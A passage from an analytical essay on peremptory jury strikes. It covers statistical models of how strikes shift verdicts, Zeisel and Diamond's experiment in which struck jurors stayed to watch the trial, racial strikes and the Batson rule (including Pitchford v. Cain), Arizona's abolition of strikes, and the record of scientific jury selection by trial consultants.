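Forecasts built from jurors' backgrounds achieved an r of about 0.1 on new jurors, and good questions about the issues in the case might achieve 0.3. The random forest in the wrongful-termination experiment reached about 0.6. Strikes that gain the defence 15 points in an evenly divided case gain it less than two when the evidence is strong.

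### How the opponent cancels the gain

When the prosecution uses its six strikes with equal skill, it removes people at the lenient end of the same forecast. The average leaning of the 12 who remain is then 0.06 standard deviations below that of the venire, so the prosecution's six strikes cancel about two thirds of the shift produced by the defence's ten. The defence still lowers the conviction rate by about five points. This gain comes entirely from its four extra strikes, since the average does not move when both sides have the same number.

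This result holds only if both sides are equally good at finding the people they want to remove. Roth and colleagues doubted that this balance would last. They worried that an overzealous, government-funded prosecution would adopt the defence's surveys and use them against defendants who could not afford to match it.

One side can also be better at choosing whom to strike because of who the potential jurors are. *Ideological Imbalance and the Peremptory Challenge* argues that race and sex identify liberal Americans better than conservative ones. It concludes that strikes based on demographic traits probably make juries more conservative, which would hurt criminal defendants and people suing for injuries.

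To see how large this effect could be, suppose each side strikes six of 24 people in an evenly divided venire. The prosecution's targets are as lenient as an r of 0.4 would predict, but the defence's targets are only as harsh as an r of 0.2 would predict. Each group of six has an average forecast 1.27 standard deviations from the middle, so the average leaning of the 12 who remain moves towards conviction by

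6 × 1.27 × (0.4 − 0.2) / 12,

or about 0.13 standard deviations. Guilty votes rise from 50% to 55%, and convictions from 45% to about 57%. Equal numbers of strikes would be no protection.

A court could try to correct an imbalance by giving one side more strikes. *Fair Numbers of Peremptory Challenges in Jury Trials* (Kadane and Kairys, 1979) presents a statistical model for choosing numbers that are fair to both sides. To correct for skill as well, the court would have to know how well each side forecasts jurors' behavior, and lawyers rarely know how well they do this. On race, at least, the two sides' strikes cancelled out in 277 civil trials, according to *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009).

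### Which way the assumptions err

Several assumptions make the 15-point gain in the worked example too large. Lawyers often leave strikes unused, and if the defence used only five of its ten, the conviction rate would fall to about 37% instead of 30%. The formula also assumes a very large venire. In a venire of 28, the most extreme people are on average slightly less extreme than the bell curve predicts, which lowers the shift only from 0.174 to about 0.169.

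The example assumes that the defence sees the full list, but most American courts use strike and replace, which makes strikes less effective. In the game with one seat, a side with the only strike can lower the expected chance of a guilty vote from 50% to 33% if it sees both people before deciding. If it must decide on the first person before seeing the second, it can lower the chance only to 37.5%, a reduction three quarters as large.

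Jurors' votes are probably not independent either, since jurors may talk before the first ballot or all misunderstand the same witness. Lopsided ballots would then be more common regardless of strikes, and a small shift in jurors' leanings would change fewer verdicts.

Other assumptions make the estimated gain too small. One is that 0.3 is the correlation between forecasts and leanings, when researchers usually measure the correlation between forecasts and votes. A vote shows which verdict a person favors but not how strongly, so a forecast that correlates at 0.3 with votes correlates at about 0.38 with leanings. With 0.38 in the example, guilty votes would fall to about 41% and convictions to 26%.

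The example also assumes that the court picks 12 jurors at random from the 18 people left after the strikes. If the court instead seated the first 12 people not struck, the defence could ignore everyone after the twenty-second name and use its ten strikes on 22 people rather than 28. This would also bring convictions down to about 26%.

The formula also doesn't account for strikes making the remaining people more alike as well as more lenient. As a result, slightly fewer of them are on the guilty side than the shift in the average implies. The difference is a fraction of a point at r = 0.3 and between one and two points at r = 0.6.

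The first-ballot table probably overstates the gain, because many of its majorities formed because the evidence was strong. When the evidence divides people evenly, a majority of seven may result from who happened to be seated, and its members may have less to persuade the others with. The table also gives the same chance of conviction for 7 guilty votes as for 11, but this seems to matter less, because Zeisel and Diamond's freehand curve rises smoothly and gives a similar answer. The strikes remove about 0.8 of a guilty vote. On the curve, each guilty vote near an even split adds 19 points to the chance of conviction, so the strikes lower that chance by about 16 points.

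The assumption that the evidence is evenly balanced raises the estimated gain the most. In 31% of Kalven and Zeisel's trials, the jurors agreed from the start, and strikes could have changed few of those verdicts. Even if the defence gained the full 15 points in all the other trials, its average gain would be about 10 points. The true average would be lower, because most of these other trials were not evenly balanced and the prosecutor could also strike jurors in nearly all of them.

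## What strikes have done to verdicts in real courts

In the worked example, the defence had ten strikes to the prosecution's six, and its four extra strikes lowered the chance of conviction by about five percentage points when the evidence was evenly balanced. Such a figure is hard to check in a real court because struck jurors go home without hearing the evidence. To get round this, Zeisel and Diamond persuaded struck jurors to stay and watch the trial, and two other teams compared trials in Arizona before and after the state abolished strikes.

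### Twelve trials with the struck jurors in court

The 12 criminal trials took place before three federal judges in northern Illinois. The only change Zeisel and Diamond made to jury selection was to have both lawyers hand in their strike lists at the same time, so that the judge could read out the names without revealing who had struck whom. Lawyers normally announce their strikes aloud, and a struck juror might then resent the side that removed him and vote against it.

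The judge then asked the struck jurors to stay on, with their usual jury pay, and almost 90% of those invited agreed. The 85 who took part watched from the front row of the public seats. They saw the exhibits and left the courtroom whenever the real jury did. At the end they voted in secret, then deliberated as a jury of their own.

Zeisel and Diamond used these votes to estimate what would have happened without strikes:

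1. They listed the first 12 people to enter the jury box whom the judge had not removed for cause. Without strikes, these people would have been the jury. On average, lawyers had struck about five of them, and the others had served on the real jury.
2. They counted the votes of the struck jurors. Nine had declined to take part, so they assumed that these people would have split the same way as others struck by the same lawyer in the same trial.
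3. They estimated the votes of the others from the real jury's first ballot. They usually knew only the overall split, so if the real jury had voted 11 to 1 for conviction, they counted each of its members as 92% of a guilty vote.
4. They read the chance of conviction for each first ballot off their freehand curve.

In one trial, a couple was accused of preparing false tax forms. Seven members of the real jury would also have sat without strikes, and they counted for 6.4 guilty votes. Four struck jurors split two to two, and a fifth, who had declined to take part, counted for a quarter of a guilty vote. The jury without strikes would therefore have had an estimated 8.65 guilty votes out of 12, or 72%, which corresponds to an 89% chance of conviction on the curve. The real jury's 11 guilty votes correspond to a 97% chance, so the strikes raised the chance of conviction by eight percentage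 points.

The table gives the results for all 12 trials. The shifts are as published, so rounding can make them differ by a point from shifts calculated from the columns beside them.

| Charge | Guilty votes, no strikes | Guilty votes, real jury | Chance of conviction, no strikes | Chance of conviction, real jury | Shift in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft evasion | 49% | 42% | 41% | 23% | −18 | Not guilty |
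| Hiding a bankrupt firm's money | 88% | 83% | 96% | 94% | −2 | Guilty |
| Extortion, two defendants | 41% | 42% | 22% | 23% | +1 | Not guilty |
| Buying a stolen television | 50% | 33% | 42% | 11% | −30 | Not guilty |
| Drugs | 77% | 83% | 91% | 94% | +3 | Guilty |
| Mail-order fraud | 53% | 50% | 55% | 42% | −13 | Not guilty |
| False loan applications | 72% | 83% | 89% | 94% | +5 | Guilty |
| Stolen cars | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | Guilty |
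| Stolen cheques | 50% | 50% | 42% | 42% | 0 | Hung jury |
| False tax forms | 72% | 92% | 89% | 97% | +8 | Guilty |
| Delaying the mail | 38% | 17% | 17% | 2% | −15 | Not guilty |
| Extortion by a politician | 67% | 33% | 84% | 12% | −72 | Not guilty |

In seven trials, the strikes changed the chance of conviction by eight points or less. In the other five, the chance fell by 13 to 72 points, and all five defendants were acquitted.

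Adding up the chances gives about 7.7 expected convictions without strikes and 6.3 with them. The strikes lowered the chance of conviction by about 11 percentage points on average. The politician's trial accounts for more than half of that drop. Without it, the average is between five and six points, close to the model's figure, though 11 trials are too few to confirm that figure.

The result for the politician's trial is fragile because it depends on two estimated votes. The figures imply that the researchers counted all six struck jurors who would have sat on that jury as guilty votes, but two of the six had declined to take part. If both had voted to acquit, the jury would have split six to six, and the shift would have been 30 points instead of 72. The draft evasion result also relies on a guess, because the court did not let the researchers learn the real jury's first ballot. They assumed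 a split of five to seven because the jurors had deliberated for a long time before acquitting.

Some of the shifts are also probably luck. If lawyers struck five people at random in an evenly divided trial, the same calculation would typically show a difference of about 1.3 guilty votes, which is worth about 25 points near an even split. Four of the five large shifts are about that size or smaller. But all five favoured the defence, which would happen by chance only one time in 32. The pattern is weaker across all 12 trials, where six shifts favoured the defence, four favoured the prosecution and two were zero.

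### How well the lawyers chose

Zeisel and Diamond also scored each lawyer's strikes. The score starts from the share of guilty votes in a pool of 28 people, the same number as in the worked example. For the prosecutor, it is

score = 100 × (share after the strikes − share before) / (best possible share − share before).

A score of 100 means the lawyer removed as many hostile jurors as the strikes allowed, and zero means the strikes left the share of hostile jurors unchanged. If the strikes raise that share, the increase is compared with the largest possible increase, and the score is negative, down to −100. In the false tax forms trial, 79% of the pool would have voted guilty, and the prosecutor's strikes raised this to 91.1%. Perfect strikes would have raised it to 100%, so the prosecutor gained 12.1 of a possible 21 percentage points, for a score of 58.

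Prosecutors scored −0.5 on average and defence lawyers +17. In an evenly divided pool, a score of 17 would cut the share of guilty votes from 50% to about 43%, the same drop that ten strikes with an r of 0.3 produced in the worked example. The defence lawyers achieved this with about half their strikes, so on these figures their forecasts had an r above 0.3.

But the scores varied so widely that the averages are imprecise. Prosecutors' scores ranged from −61 to +62 and defence lawyers' from −62 to +48. With 12 trials, the defence's true average could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 40. In the politician's trial, the prosecutor mostly removed people who would have voted to convict and scored −61, while the defence scored +19.

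A bad score mattered little when the evidence was strong. The defence had its worst score in the stolen cars trial, but no more than two people in the pool would have voted to acquit, and the real jury was unanimous from the start.

### Jurors whose votes did not count

The struck jurors knew that their votes would not send anyone to prison. Zeisel and Diamond had evidence that this might matter from a second shadow jury, which they seated in 11 of the trials. They drew it from people in the venire who had not been questioned individually, and called it the "English jury" because English lawyers hardly ever used strikes. Of the 109 English jurors, 80% voted guilty on the first ballot, compared with 64% of the real and struck jurors combined. The English juries would have convicted in all 11 trials, including two in which the judge would have acquitted.

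If struck jurors were also more likely to convict because their votes had no consequences, the juries without strikes would look too harsh, and strikes would seem to help the defence more than they did. The average gain was only half a vote out of 12, with guilty votes averaging 63% without strikes and 59% on the real juries. Struck jurors filled a little over two fifths of the seats on the juries without strikes, so the whole gain would disappear if watching made them nine or ten points more likely to vote guilty, and the English jurors were 16 points more likely to do so.

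Zeisel and Diamond concluded that the struck jurors did not share this bias. The defence had made more strikes and aimed them better, so the researchers expected struck jurors to lean clearly towards guilt. The gap was small, with 66% of struck jurors voting guilty compared with 61% of real jurors, which suggested no extra bias.

This argument is partly circular, because the evidence that the defence aimed its strikes better comes from the struck jurors' own votes. If only watching the trial made people readier to convict, the defence's strikes would look well aimed and the prosecution's badly aimed, which is the pattern in the scores. The judge had questioned the struck jurors individually, unlike the English jurors, and this might have protected them from becoming harsher. Nobody knows whether the English jurors were harsher because they weren't questioned or because they weren't responsible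 for the verdict.

The trial judges' opinions are a partial check that doesn't depend on the struck jurors' votes. When asked how they would have decided, the judges agreed with all five convictions but only one of the six acquittals. The five acquittals they disagreed with came in the five trials with large shifts, and they called the acquittals in the three trials with the largest shifts "without merit". This suggests that those juries really were lenient, but it doesn't show that the lawyers made them so, because a jury that was lenient by chance would also disagree with the judge and differ from the jury without strikes. Some of the disagreement may also be due to the charges, since jurors often sympathise with draft evaders or think a case over a $50 television is hardly worth a trial.

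The 12 trials were not a random sample either. Both sides had to agree to take part, and prosecutors refused in two extortion cases against police officers. Judge and jury agreed in only half the trials, far less often than usual, which suggests the sample had an unusually high share of cases where the choice of jurors could matter.

Zeisel and Diamond concluded that lawyers win some cases with their strikes, and that this happens with some frequency. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The two sides' scores in the same trial were often far apart, which is a reason to doubt that the contest between the lawyers keeps juries balanced.

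### Strikes and race

In most courts researchers can't learn how struck jurors would have voted, but they can often learn their race. *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges*, by McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, collects several studies of strikes by race. In 173 capital trials in North Carolina, prosecutors struck 52.6% of the eligible Black people and 25.7% of everyone else. In 2019, prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, struck Black people at a rate 40% above their share of the venire. Defence lawyers there struck Black people at a rate 57% below their share, and struck white people disproportionately.

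When the two sides aim at different groups, their strikes can cancel out. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury*, by Shari Diamond and three colleagues, examined 277 civil trials and found that each side's strikes were related to jurors' race, but that the racial make-up of the juries ended up much as it would have been without them. Halper and Kashner, who cite the study, add that strikes may still have changed other traits of the jury that nobody recorded. Even if strikes cancel out on average, one side's strikes may not be offset in some trials.

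One side's strikes are harder for the other to cancel out when one group is small. Suppose a pool has 36 white people and five Black people, and the prosecutor strikes four of the five. To restore the original proportions, the defence would have to strike about 29 of the white people, far more than any court allows.

In 2006, a Mississippi jury of 11 white people and one Black person sentenced Terry Pitchford, a Black man, to death for his part in a robbery in which his accomplice killed a shopkeeper. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi man on death row*, the prosecutor, Doug Evans, used seven strikes, four of them against Black people, and had written "B" or "W" beside the names on his list. Five of the 41 potential jurors were Black, and a prosecutor who struck seven people at random would remove at least four of those five about once in 600 trials.

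### Batson and its record

Under the Supreme Court's *Batson* rule, the side that objects to a strike must first point to facts that suggest discrimination. The other side then gives a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether that reason is genuine. The Court first applied the rule to prosecutors who struck people of the defendant's own race. In 1991 it let defendants of any race object, and in 1992 it let prosecutors object to the defence's strikes.

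The third step is the hardest, because a lawyer can nearly always find a reason other than race. When Pitchford's lawyers objected, the judge asked for a neutral reason for each strike, according to Denning's *Case Summary* (2026). Evans said that one person had come back from lunch 15 minutes late, two had brothers with convictions for violent crimes, and the fourth was young, unmarried and a father, like Pitchford, according to CBS News in *Supreme Court sides with Black death row inmate who alleged racial discrimination*. A lawyer with no interest in race might strike people for the same reasons, so the reasons alone cannot show whether race motivated Evans.

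The judge accepted the reasons and moved on. On 28 May 2026, in *Pitchford v. Cain*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Pitchford because the third step had never taken place. The Court did not decide whether Evans had discriminated (Mississippi Public Broadcasting, *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi death row inmate in jury discrimination case*). News reports disagree about the consequences. CBS News reported that the ruling invalidated the conviction and left the state free to try Pitchford again, while Mississippi Public Broadcasting reported that it did not automatically give him a new trial. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, described the decision as narrow and applying only to Pitchford.

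Evans had also prosecuted Curtis Flowers, whose conviction the Supreme Court overturned in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules for Black death row inmate from Mississippi* (2026). Pitchford's appeals lasted 20 years, and most objections never get that far. McMurdie and colleagues report that Arizona's appeal courts found an error in 4.4% of the *Batson* claims they decided. By 2010, more than 100 defendants in Tennessee had made such claims on appeal, and none had won a reversal.

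The low success rate doesn't measure how often lawyers discriminate, because some of these claims were surely weak and the rule may deter some strikes. But judges looking at the same strikes do reach opposite conclusions. Over 17 years, six judges who considered one defendant's claim found a violation and 16 did not, according to a count by Justice Breyer that Halper and Kashner quote.

Washington State made strikes easier to challenge in 2018. A judge there must refuse a strike if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor in it, whatever the lawyer's motive. McMurdie and colleagues cite a count in which the state's appeal courts reversed one decision on a strike between 1995 and 2017, and at least eight since the new rule. California adopted a similar test. Arizona considered one but abolished strikes instead.

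### Arizona after abolition

Paul McMurdie and his colleagues compared Maricopa County's trials in 2019 with those in 2022, the first year without strikes. McMurdie had a stake in the results because he was one of two judges on Arizona's Court of Appeals who had petitioned to abolish strikes.

Criminal juries became somewhat more diverse. The share of jurors who identified as people of colour was 6% higher than in 2019, and the share who identified as Hispanic was 15% higher. The gap between the non-white shares of the venire and the jury shrank by about a third. On civil juries, the share of people of colour also rose, but the share of Hispanic jurors fell by 4%.

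Critics had warned that stubborn or biased jurors would now get onto juries and cause more deadlocks. In 2019, 27 of 409 criminal juries hung, and in 2022, 13 of 195 did, just under 7% in both years. These numbers are too small to rule out a rise or fall of about four points. A large rise was unlikely anyway, because lawyers who forecast poorly would seldom have recognised a future holdout.

McMurdie and colleagues also examined more than 1,800 charges that reached a jury's verdict. Juries convicted on 81.9% of charges in 2019 and on 79.0% in the later period, which ran until April 2023. A three-point difference could easily be chance even if the verdicts were independent, and the uncertainty is larger because one jury often decides several charges against the same defendant. Still, the figures are evidence against the fear that abolition would lead to many more convictions.

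Halper and Kashner instead asked whether abolition changed the gap in jury conviction rates between Hispanic and other defendants. Court records in Maricopa County do not give ethnicity, so they inferred it from surnames using census data, and most names made the classification fairly clear. They compared defendants who faced the same charge in the same year, and used New Mexico, which kept its strikes, to account for anything that affected both states. The table shows how many percentage points more often juries convicted Hispanic defendants than others.

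| | 2018–2021 | 2022–2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maricopa County | +7.5 | −5.6 | −13.1 |
| New Mexico | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Subtracting New Mexico's change from Maricopa's gives a fall of 13.3 points. Other versions of the analysis gave falls of between 13 and 17 points. The standard error of the main estimate is five points, so the true fall could plausibly be from about 3 to 23 points.

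### A gap can close while the overall rate barely moves

A fall of 13 points in the gap may seem hard to reconcile with a conviction rate that fell by only three. The two figures measure different things. If h is the share of defendants who are Hispanic, the overall rate is

overall = h × Hispanic rate + (1 − h) × rate for everyone else.

The gap between the two group rates can change a lot if one rate falls while the other rises. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of defendants are Hispanic. The table shows the only group rates that would then fit both the overall rates in McMurdie and colleagues and gaps of about +8 and −6 points.

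| | Before abolition | After abolition |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic defendants | 86.7% | 75.4% |
| Other defendants | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Gap | +8.0 points | −6.0 points |
| Everyone | 81.9% | 79.0% |

On these figures, the conviction rate fell by about 11 points for Hispanic defendants and rose by about three for everyone else. If the overall rate had not changed, the conviction rate would have fallen by about eight points for Hispanic defendants and risen by about six for the others. The gap changes by about 14 points in both cases, so a defence lawyer cannot tell from the gap alone whether abolition helped her client. She also needs to know whether the change came mostly from fewer convictions of Hispanic defendants or from more convictions of others.

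### Whether the strikes caused the gap

As one of several checks, Halper and Kashner looked at trials decided by a judge alone, which abolishing strikes should not affect. They found no significant change. But their estimate was a rise of 8 points with a standard error of 22, so the check could not have detected a fall of 13 points and neither supports nor undermines their conclusion.

They also looked for changes in which cases reached a jury. If Hispanic defendants expected fairer juries, more of those with weak defences might risk a trial, which would hide part of the improvement. They found no significant change in the share of cases that went to trial or ended in a guilty plea. However, juries decide only about 1.25% of cases in Maricopa County, so a change of a quarter of a percentage point would look negligible in the data while adding or removing a fifth of the trials. The number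 of criminal juries also fell from 409 in 2019 to 195 in 2022, after abolition, and the pandemic had disrupted the courts in between. The cases that juries heard may therefore have changed in ways the records do not show.

The most persuasive check compares judges. Before 2022, judges whose trials showed a large gap in one four-year period tended to show a large gap in the next, with a slope of about 0.69. After abolition the slope was −0.27, not significantly different from zero, so the gap fell most for the judges whose gap had been largest, as one would expect if strikes had been producing it. Part of the change in slope could still be a statistical artefact. The last period before abolition included the pandemic, when there were few trials, so each judge's gap was measured less accurately, and that alone would flatten the slope.

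The jurors' ethnicity also doesn't easily explain the size of the effect. Fewer than 20% of Maricopa's jurors in 2019 were Hispanic, and a 15% increase would bring that to 23% at most. On a jury of ten, that is one extra Hispanic juror for every three or four juries. Even if each of them was certain to acquit and replaced someone certain to convict, the chance of conviction in an evenly divided trial would fall by about six or seven points, which is half the estimated effect. It would fall by less in clear cases.

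Counting jurors may miss some of the effect of strikes, though. In the Florida trials, a single Black person in a randomly chosen jury pool was enough to remove a 16-point gap in conviction rates between Black and white defendants. Halper and Kashner suggest that strikes might also have removed sympathetic jurors of every ethnicity, but they had no data on jurors to test this. The simplest explanation may be that the true effect is near the lower end of their range.

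Along with its strikes, Arizona changed how it questioned and paid jurors. Its new rules directed judges to allow more time for questioning and to stop coaxing jurors into promising to be fair, and encouraged questionnaires written for the case. According to McMurdie and colleagues, 85% of Maricopa's judges were using such questionnaires by April 2022, and 91% reported that they had cut back or abandoned the coaxing. Extra pay for jurors followed in September. These changes could have led judges to remove more biased people for cause, or brought different people to court. The estimated fall in the gap therefore reflects all the changes together, and nobody has separated the part due to strikes.

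New Mexico's lawyers kept their strikes throughout, yet its juries convicted Hispanic and other defendants at nearly the same rate, so strikes don't always produce a gap in conviction rates. One possible reason is that an equal number of strikes removes a larger share of a small group than of a large one, and Hispanic people make up nearly 48% of New Mexico's population, compared with 31% of Maricopa's.

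## What trial consultants do and how they have fared in tests

Social scientists first helped to choose a jury as volunteers for the defence in the trial of Philip Berrigan, a Catholic priest, and six other opponents of the Vietnam War. The US government had accused them of conspiring to destroy draft records and to kidnap Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. The trial took place in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where, according to Cleary, polling suggested that eight in ten registered voters held views unfavourable to the defence.

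The sociologist Jay Schulman and the social psychologist Richard Christie led the effort to work out which jurors the defence should want. Accounts date this work to either 1971 or 1972. Cleary gives 1971, which is probably right for the survey, but the trial ran into the following spring. UPI's *Berrigan Jury In Recess* (1972) reported on 3 April that the jury was still deliberating.

### The Harrisburg survey

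Schulman and Christie explained their method in a 1974 MPR radio interview, *Jay Schulman and Richard Christie on Wounded Knee trial jury selection*. They took names at regular intervals from the list of registered voters, questioned 840 people by telephone and interviewed about 240 at length in person. If the two groups did not overlap, they add up to the "over 1,000" residents in Cleary's account. About 40 volunteers did the interviewing, and the defence spent roughly $400.

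The survey was meant to show how age, religion, education and occupation together shape people's attitudes to authority, the government and defendants like these. These patterns differ from place to place, so the team had to run a new survey for each trial. Before the 1974 trial of two leaders of the American Indian occupation of Wounded Knee, South Dakota, the team surveyed the area around St Paul, Minnesota. They found sympathy for American Indians among conservatives as well as liberals, so a juror's politics would have been a poor guide to their sympathies.

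The wording and setting of a survey also affect what people admit. In South Dakota, the defence's interviewers judged 60% of people to be irretrievably prejudiced against American Indians. In another survey, done by letter, the figure was 38%. People had to have their replies notarised, and Schulman and Christie thought this discouraged them from admitting prejudice.

The Harrisburg jury could not agree on the main charges and convicted only on a minor one, smuggling letters out of a prison. The defence counted this as a victory, but the evidence may explain the result just as well as the choice of jurors does. The government's main witness was an FBI informant, and the jurors asked to read the full transcript of his testimony. In the radio interview, the two men themselves described the paid informers in these trials as unconvincing and said that jurors took the burden of proof very seriously.

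### From the survey to the jury box

The 1975 trial of Joan Little in North Carolina is better documented and shows what consultants do after the survey. Little, a young Black woman, was charged with murdering a white jailer, who had died of ice-pick wounds in her cell. Her defence expected jurors' attitudes to race and rape to matter. In *The Uses of Social Science in Trials with Political and Racial Overtones*, McConahay, Mullin and Frederick (1977) describe how they helped to choose the jury.

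They began with a random survey of Wake County, where the trial took place, and spent about $35,000 turning it into a forecast. A computer program divided the respondents into groups with similar opinions about Little's guilt, such as young Democrats with a college education. Within each group, a regression found which other traits correlated with those opinions. These might be sex, religious attitudes and income in one group, and the magazines people read in another.

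McConahay and colleagues expected this model to be 85% to 95% accurate. In an evenly divided population, that would mean a correlation of 0.7 to 0.9 between forecasts and opinions, far above the 0.3 or 0.4 that attitude questions have achieved elsewhere. Dividing a sample into small groups also makes it more likely that a model will fit chance patterns. In a group of 40 people, three useless predictors would explain about 8% of the variance by chance. The model's accuracy can't be judged from the verdict, because all 12 jurors voted to acquit and the people the defence rejected never voted.

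In court, the team added ratings of each prospective juror's behaviour. Three psychologists scored authoritarianism from 0 to 30, using a method Christie had developed for the Harrisburg trial. Other observers watched posture, eye contact, pauses and tone of voice, and scored how favourable the person seemed to the defence from 1 to 5. The lawyers, Little and a psychic also gave opinions. The researchers valued the psychic partly for the publicity.

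The team then met, and each scientist read out an estimate written beforehand so that nobody could influence it. The different sources of advice agreed in about 90% of cases. But the observers were all watching the same person answer the same questions, so their agreement could have come from a shared mistaken impression.

The average authoritarianism rating was 21 among everyone questioned and 13 among the 12 jurors who decided the case. Choosing people with low ratings lowers the average even if the ratings are worthless, but these were probably informative, because they had a correlation of 0.82 with the answers of seated jurors and some rejected ones on a separate authoritarianism scale. The team therefore obtained a less authoritarian jury. The effect on the verdict is less certain, because authoritarianism is only modestly related to votes.

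Before the twelfth juror was chosen, the defence had used only one of its 14 strikes, while the prosecution had used eight of its nine. The defence lawyers mostly removed people by asking questions whose answers disqualified them. Some admitted that they had already made up their minds, and others said they would hold it against Little if she did not testify, which the Constitution forbids. Because challenges for cause are unlimited, a side that can persuade the judge to grant them can change the jury far more than its strikes alone would allow.

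The forecast also helped the defence decide when to wait for a better juror. Prospective jurors had filled in a questionnaire with their summons, so the team could estimate how many friendly people were still to come and turn down a merely acceptable juror. Reporters remarked that anyone would have known to choose waitresses from a health-food restaurant. McConahay and colleagues replied that the defence had seats left for the waitresses only because it had not already filled them with secretaries and IBM engineers.

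### Moving the trial instead

McConahay and colleagues thought their most important contribution was the surveys that persuaded the judge to move the trial out of eastern North Carolina, rather than their work on choosing jurors. The table shows some survey results from Beaufort County, where the jailer died; neighbouring Pitt County, where the judge first proposed to hold the trial; and Orange County, in the more urban central part of the state.

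| | Beaufort | Pitt | Orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard "a lot" about the case | 76% | 76% | 78% |
| Did not believe Little had killed in self-defence | 38% | 36% | 18% |
| Believed that Black women had lower morals and Black people were more violent | 63% | 64% | 35% |

The judge chose Wake County, which is in the same region as Orange. If Wake's residents resembled Orange's, the move cut the share of people who rejected self-defence from 38% to 18%. If opinion follows a bell curve, that is a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations. By comparison, if the defence strikes ten of 28 people using forecasts that correlate with their actual leanings at r = 0.3, the average leaning shifts by only 0.17 standard deviations. Even perfect forecasts would shift it by 0.58.

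The comparison is rough because these were pretrial opinions, and the evidence would have changed some of them. It still suggests that choosing where jurors come from can achieve more than striking individuals, and the opponent cannot use its own strikes to restore the original population. The prosecution could only argue to the judge against the move.

### From volunteers to a trade

Consulting firms multiplied in the 1980s, and the typical client became a wealthy litigant, often a company in a civil suit. Cleary describes how MCI, a telephone company, used scientific jury selection in its 1980 antitrust suit against AT&T and won $600 million. In expensive civil cases, both sides now usually hire consultants. Cleary gives fees of $75 to $300 an hour, and $50,000 to $100,000 for help choosing a jury, although some firms offered a cheaper version for $2,000.

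Franklin Strier made the best-known estimate of the trade's size in 1999, putting it at $400 million a year, with more than 400 firms and 700 practitioners. That is about $570,000 per practitioner, or about 1,900 billed hours a year at $300 an hour, the top of Cleary's range. Either the estimate was too high or much of the money paid for surveys, mock trials and other costs. A 1999 figure is also a poor guide to the trade in 2026.

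Trial consultants in the United States need no licence. The American Society of Trial Consultants, founded in 1982, has a professional code, which Strier called "anemic". Consultants also advertise win-loss records that clients cannot check.

Clients cannot tell from a few verdicts whether a consultant has helped, and when $10 million is at stake, even the chance of a small gain can justify the fee. The growth of the trade is therefore weak evidence that consultants are effective, although some defenders have argued that the market would have driven out a useless service.

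### Horowitz's experiment

The most direct comparison of the consultants' approach with a lawyer's intuition is an experiment by Horowitz (1980), in *Juror Selection*. He recruited 48 law students to act as defence lawyers and trained each in either the conventional method, which relies on a lawyer's judgement, or a method that uses statistical relationships between people's traits and their verdicts.

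Horowitz assigned the students at random to one of four criminal cases and gave them a written summary of the evidence. The 69 mock jurors, who were taking evening courses at the University of Toledo, filled in a sheet with their age, sex, occupation, marital status and address. The students questioned the jurors and picked those who seemed most likely to acquit. The jurors then listened to a recording of the case and decided individually how guilty the defendant was.

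The statistical method picked favourable jurors better than intuition did in cases where its predictors were strongly related to verdicts, and worse where the relationships were weak or absent. Across all four cases, it had no advantage.

The reversal makes sense because a student who follows a formula will keep using it when its traits have nothing to do with the case, while one who relies on judgement can respond to what a juror says. It also fits the evidence that no profile of a good juror works across different kinds of case.

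The overall result is less informative because the groups were probably small. With two methods and four cases, an even division would leave only six students in each group, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either method. Law students also lack whatever trial lawyers learn from experience, though Cleary cites research in which trial lawyers chose jurors no better than undergraduates did.

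A consultant who could recognise the cases with strong predictors would know when to trust the formula. Diamond concluded in her 1990 review that nobody had found a way to do this. A consultant could hold back some survey respondents as a test, as Baker did with his jurors, and ignore a forecast that fails on them. But this test would not show how hearing the evidence changes jurors' minds.

### Why winning clients prove little

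Most claims for scientific jury selection rest on verdicts. Cleary reports that many of the political trials of the 1970s ended well for the side with social scientists, citing Frederick's *Social Science Involvement in Voir Dire* (1984). Jeffrey Frederick had done this work himself, as the person in charge of the forecasts for Joan Little's defence.

Several things other than jury selection could explain such a record. A client who can pay for a consultant can usually pay for a better lawyer, and a lawyer careful enough to hire a consultant probably prepares carefully in other ways. The political defendants of the 1970s were mostly poor, but they attracted committed lawyers and dozens of volunteers, and some of the prosecutions were weak. Without similar trials in which the defence had no consultants, nobody can tell how many of these defendants would have gone free anyway.

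The McMartin trial in Los Angeles shows why winning one case is weak evidence that trial consultants helped. Raymond Buckey and his mother, Peggy McMartin Buckey, were accused of molesting children at a preschool. Fukurai, Butler and Krooth (1994), in *Sociologists in Action*, describe their work as consultants for the defence. They sent a questionnaire to 1,000 people on the court's list of qualified jurors, and 407 replied. Of those with an opinion, 97% believed that at least some of the children had been abused.

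The court then gave a questionnaire to the 205 people called for the trial. Answers to some questions distinguished people who had already decided on guilt from those who had not. One of these questions asked whether children could be trained to testify about things that had never happened. The consultants combined the replies with observers' ratings of each person in court and ranked all 205 from least to most biased. Of the seven characteristics the observers rated, the consultants gave the most weight to "gut reaction", although the method was meant to replace intuition.

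All the jurors and the six alternates had said they were unsure of the defendants' guilt. Two other people had thought the defendants probably not guilty and six had thought at least one definitely guilty, but none of these eight served. In 1990 the jury acquitted on 52 counts and could not agree on the other 13.

Fukurai and colleagues credit their method with producing an open-minded jury. But the prosecution had consultants too, and its case had serious gaps. Investigators had found no adult witness and none of the photographs or secret tunnels described in the allegations. When prosecutors retried Raymond Buckey on some of the remaining counts, another jury also failed to agree. Cleary lists the trial among the successes of Jo-Ellan Dimitrius, a consultant who describes reading people as "neither a science nor an innate gift". Because the acquittal can be claimed as a success for two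 such different approaches, it is a weak test of either.

Comparing verdicts could work only with far more trials. If consultants raised a client's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, researchers would need roughly 1,600 trials with consultants and 1,600 similar trials without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to assign consultants at random, perhaps among clients of public defenders, to remove the effects of money and better lawyers.

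### The Mitchell–Stans trial

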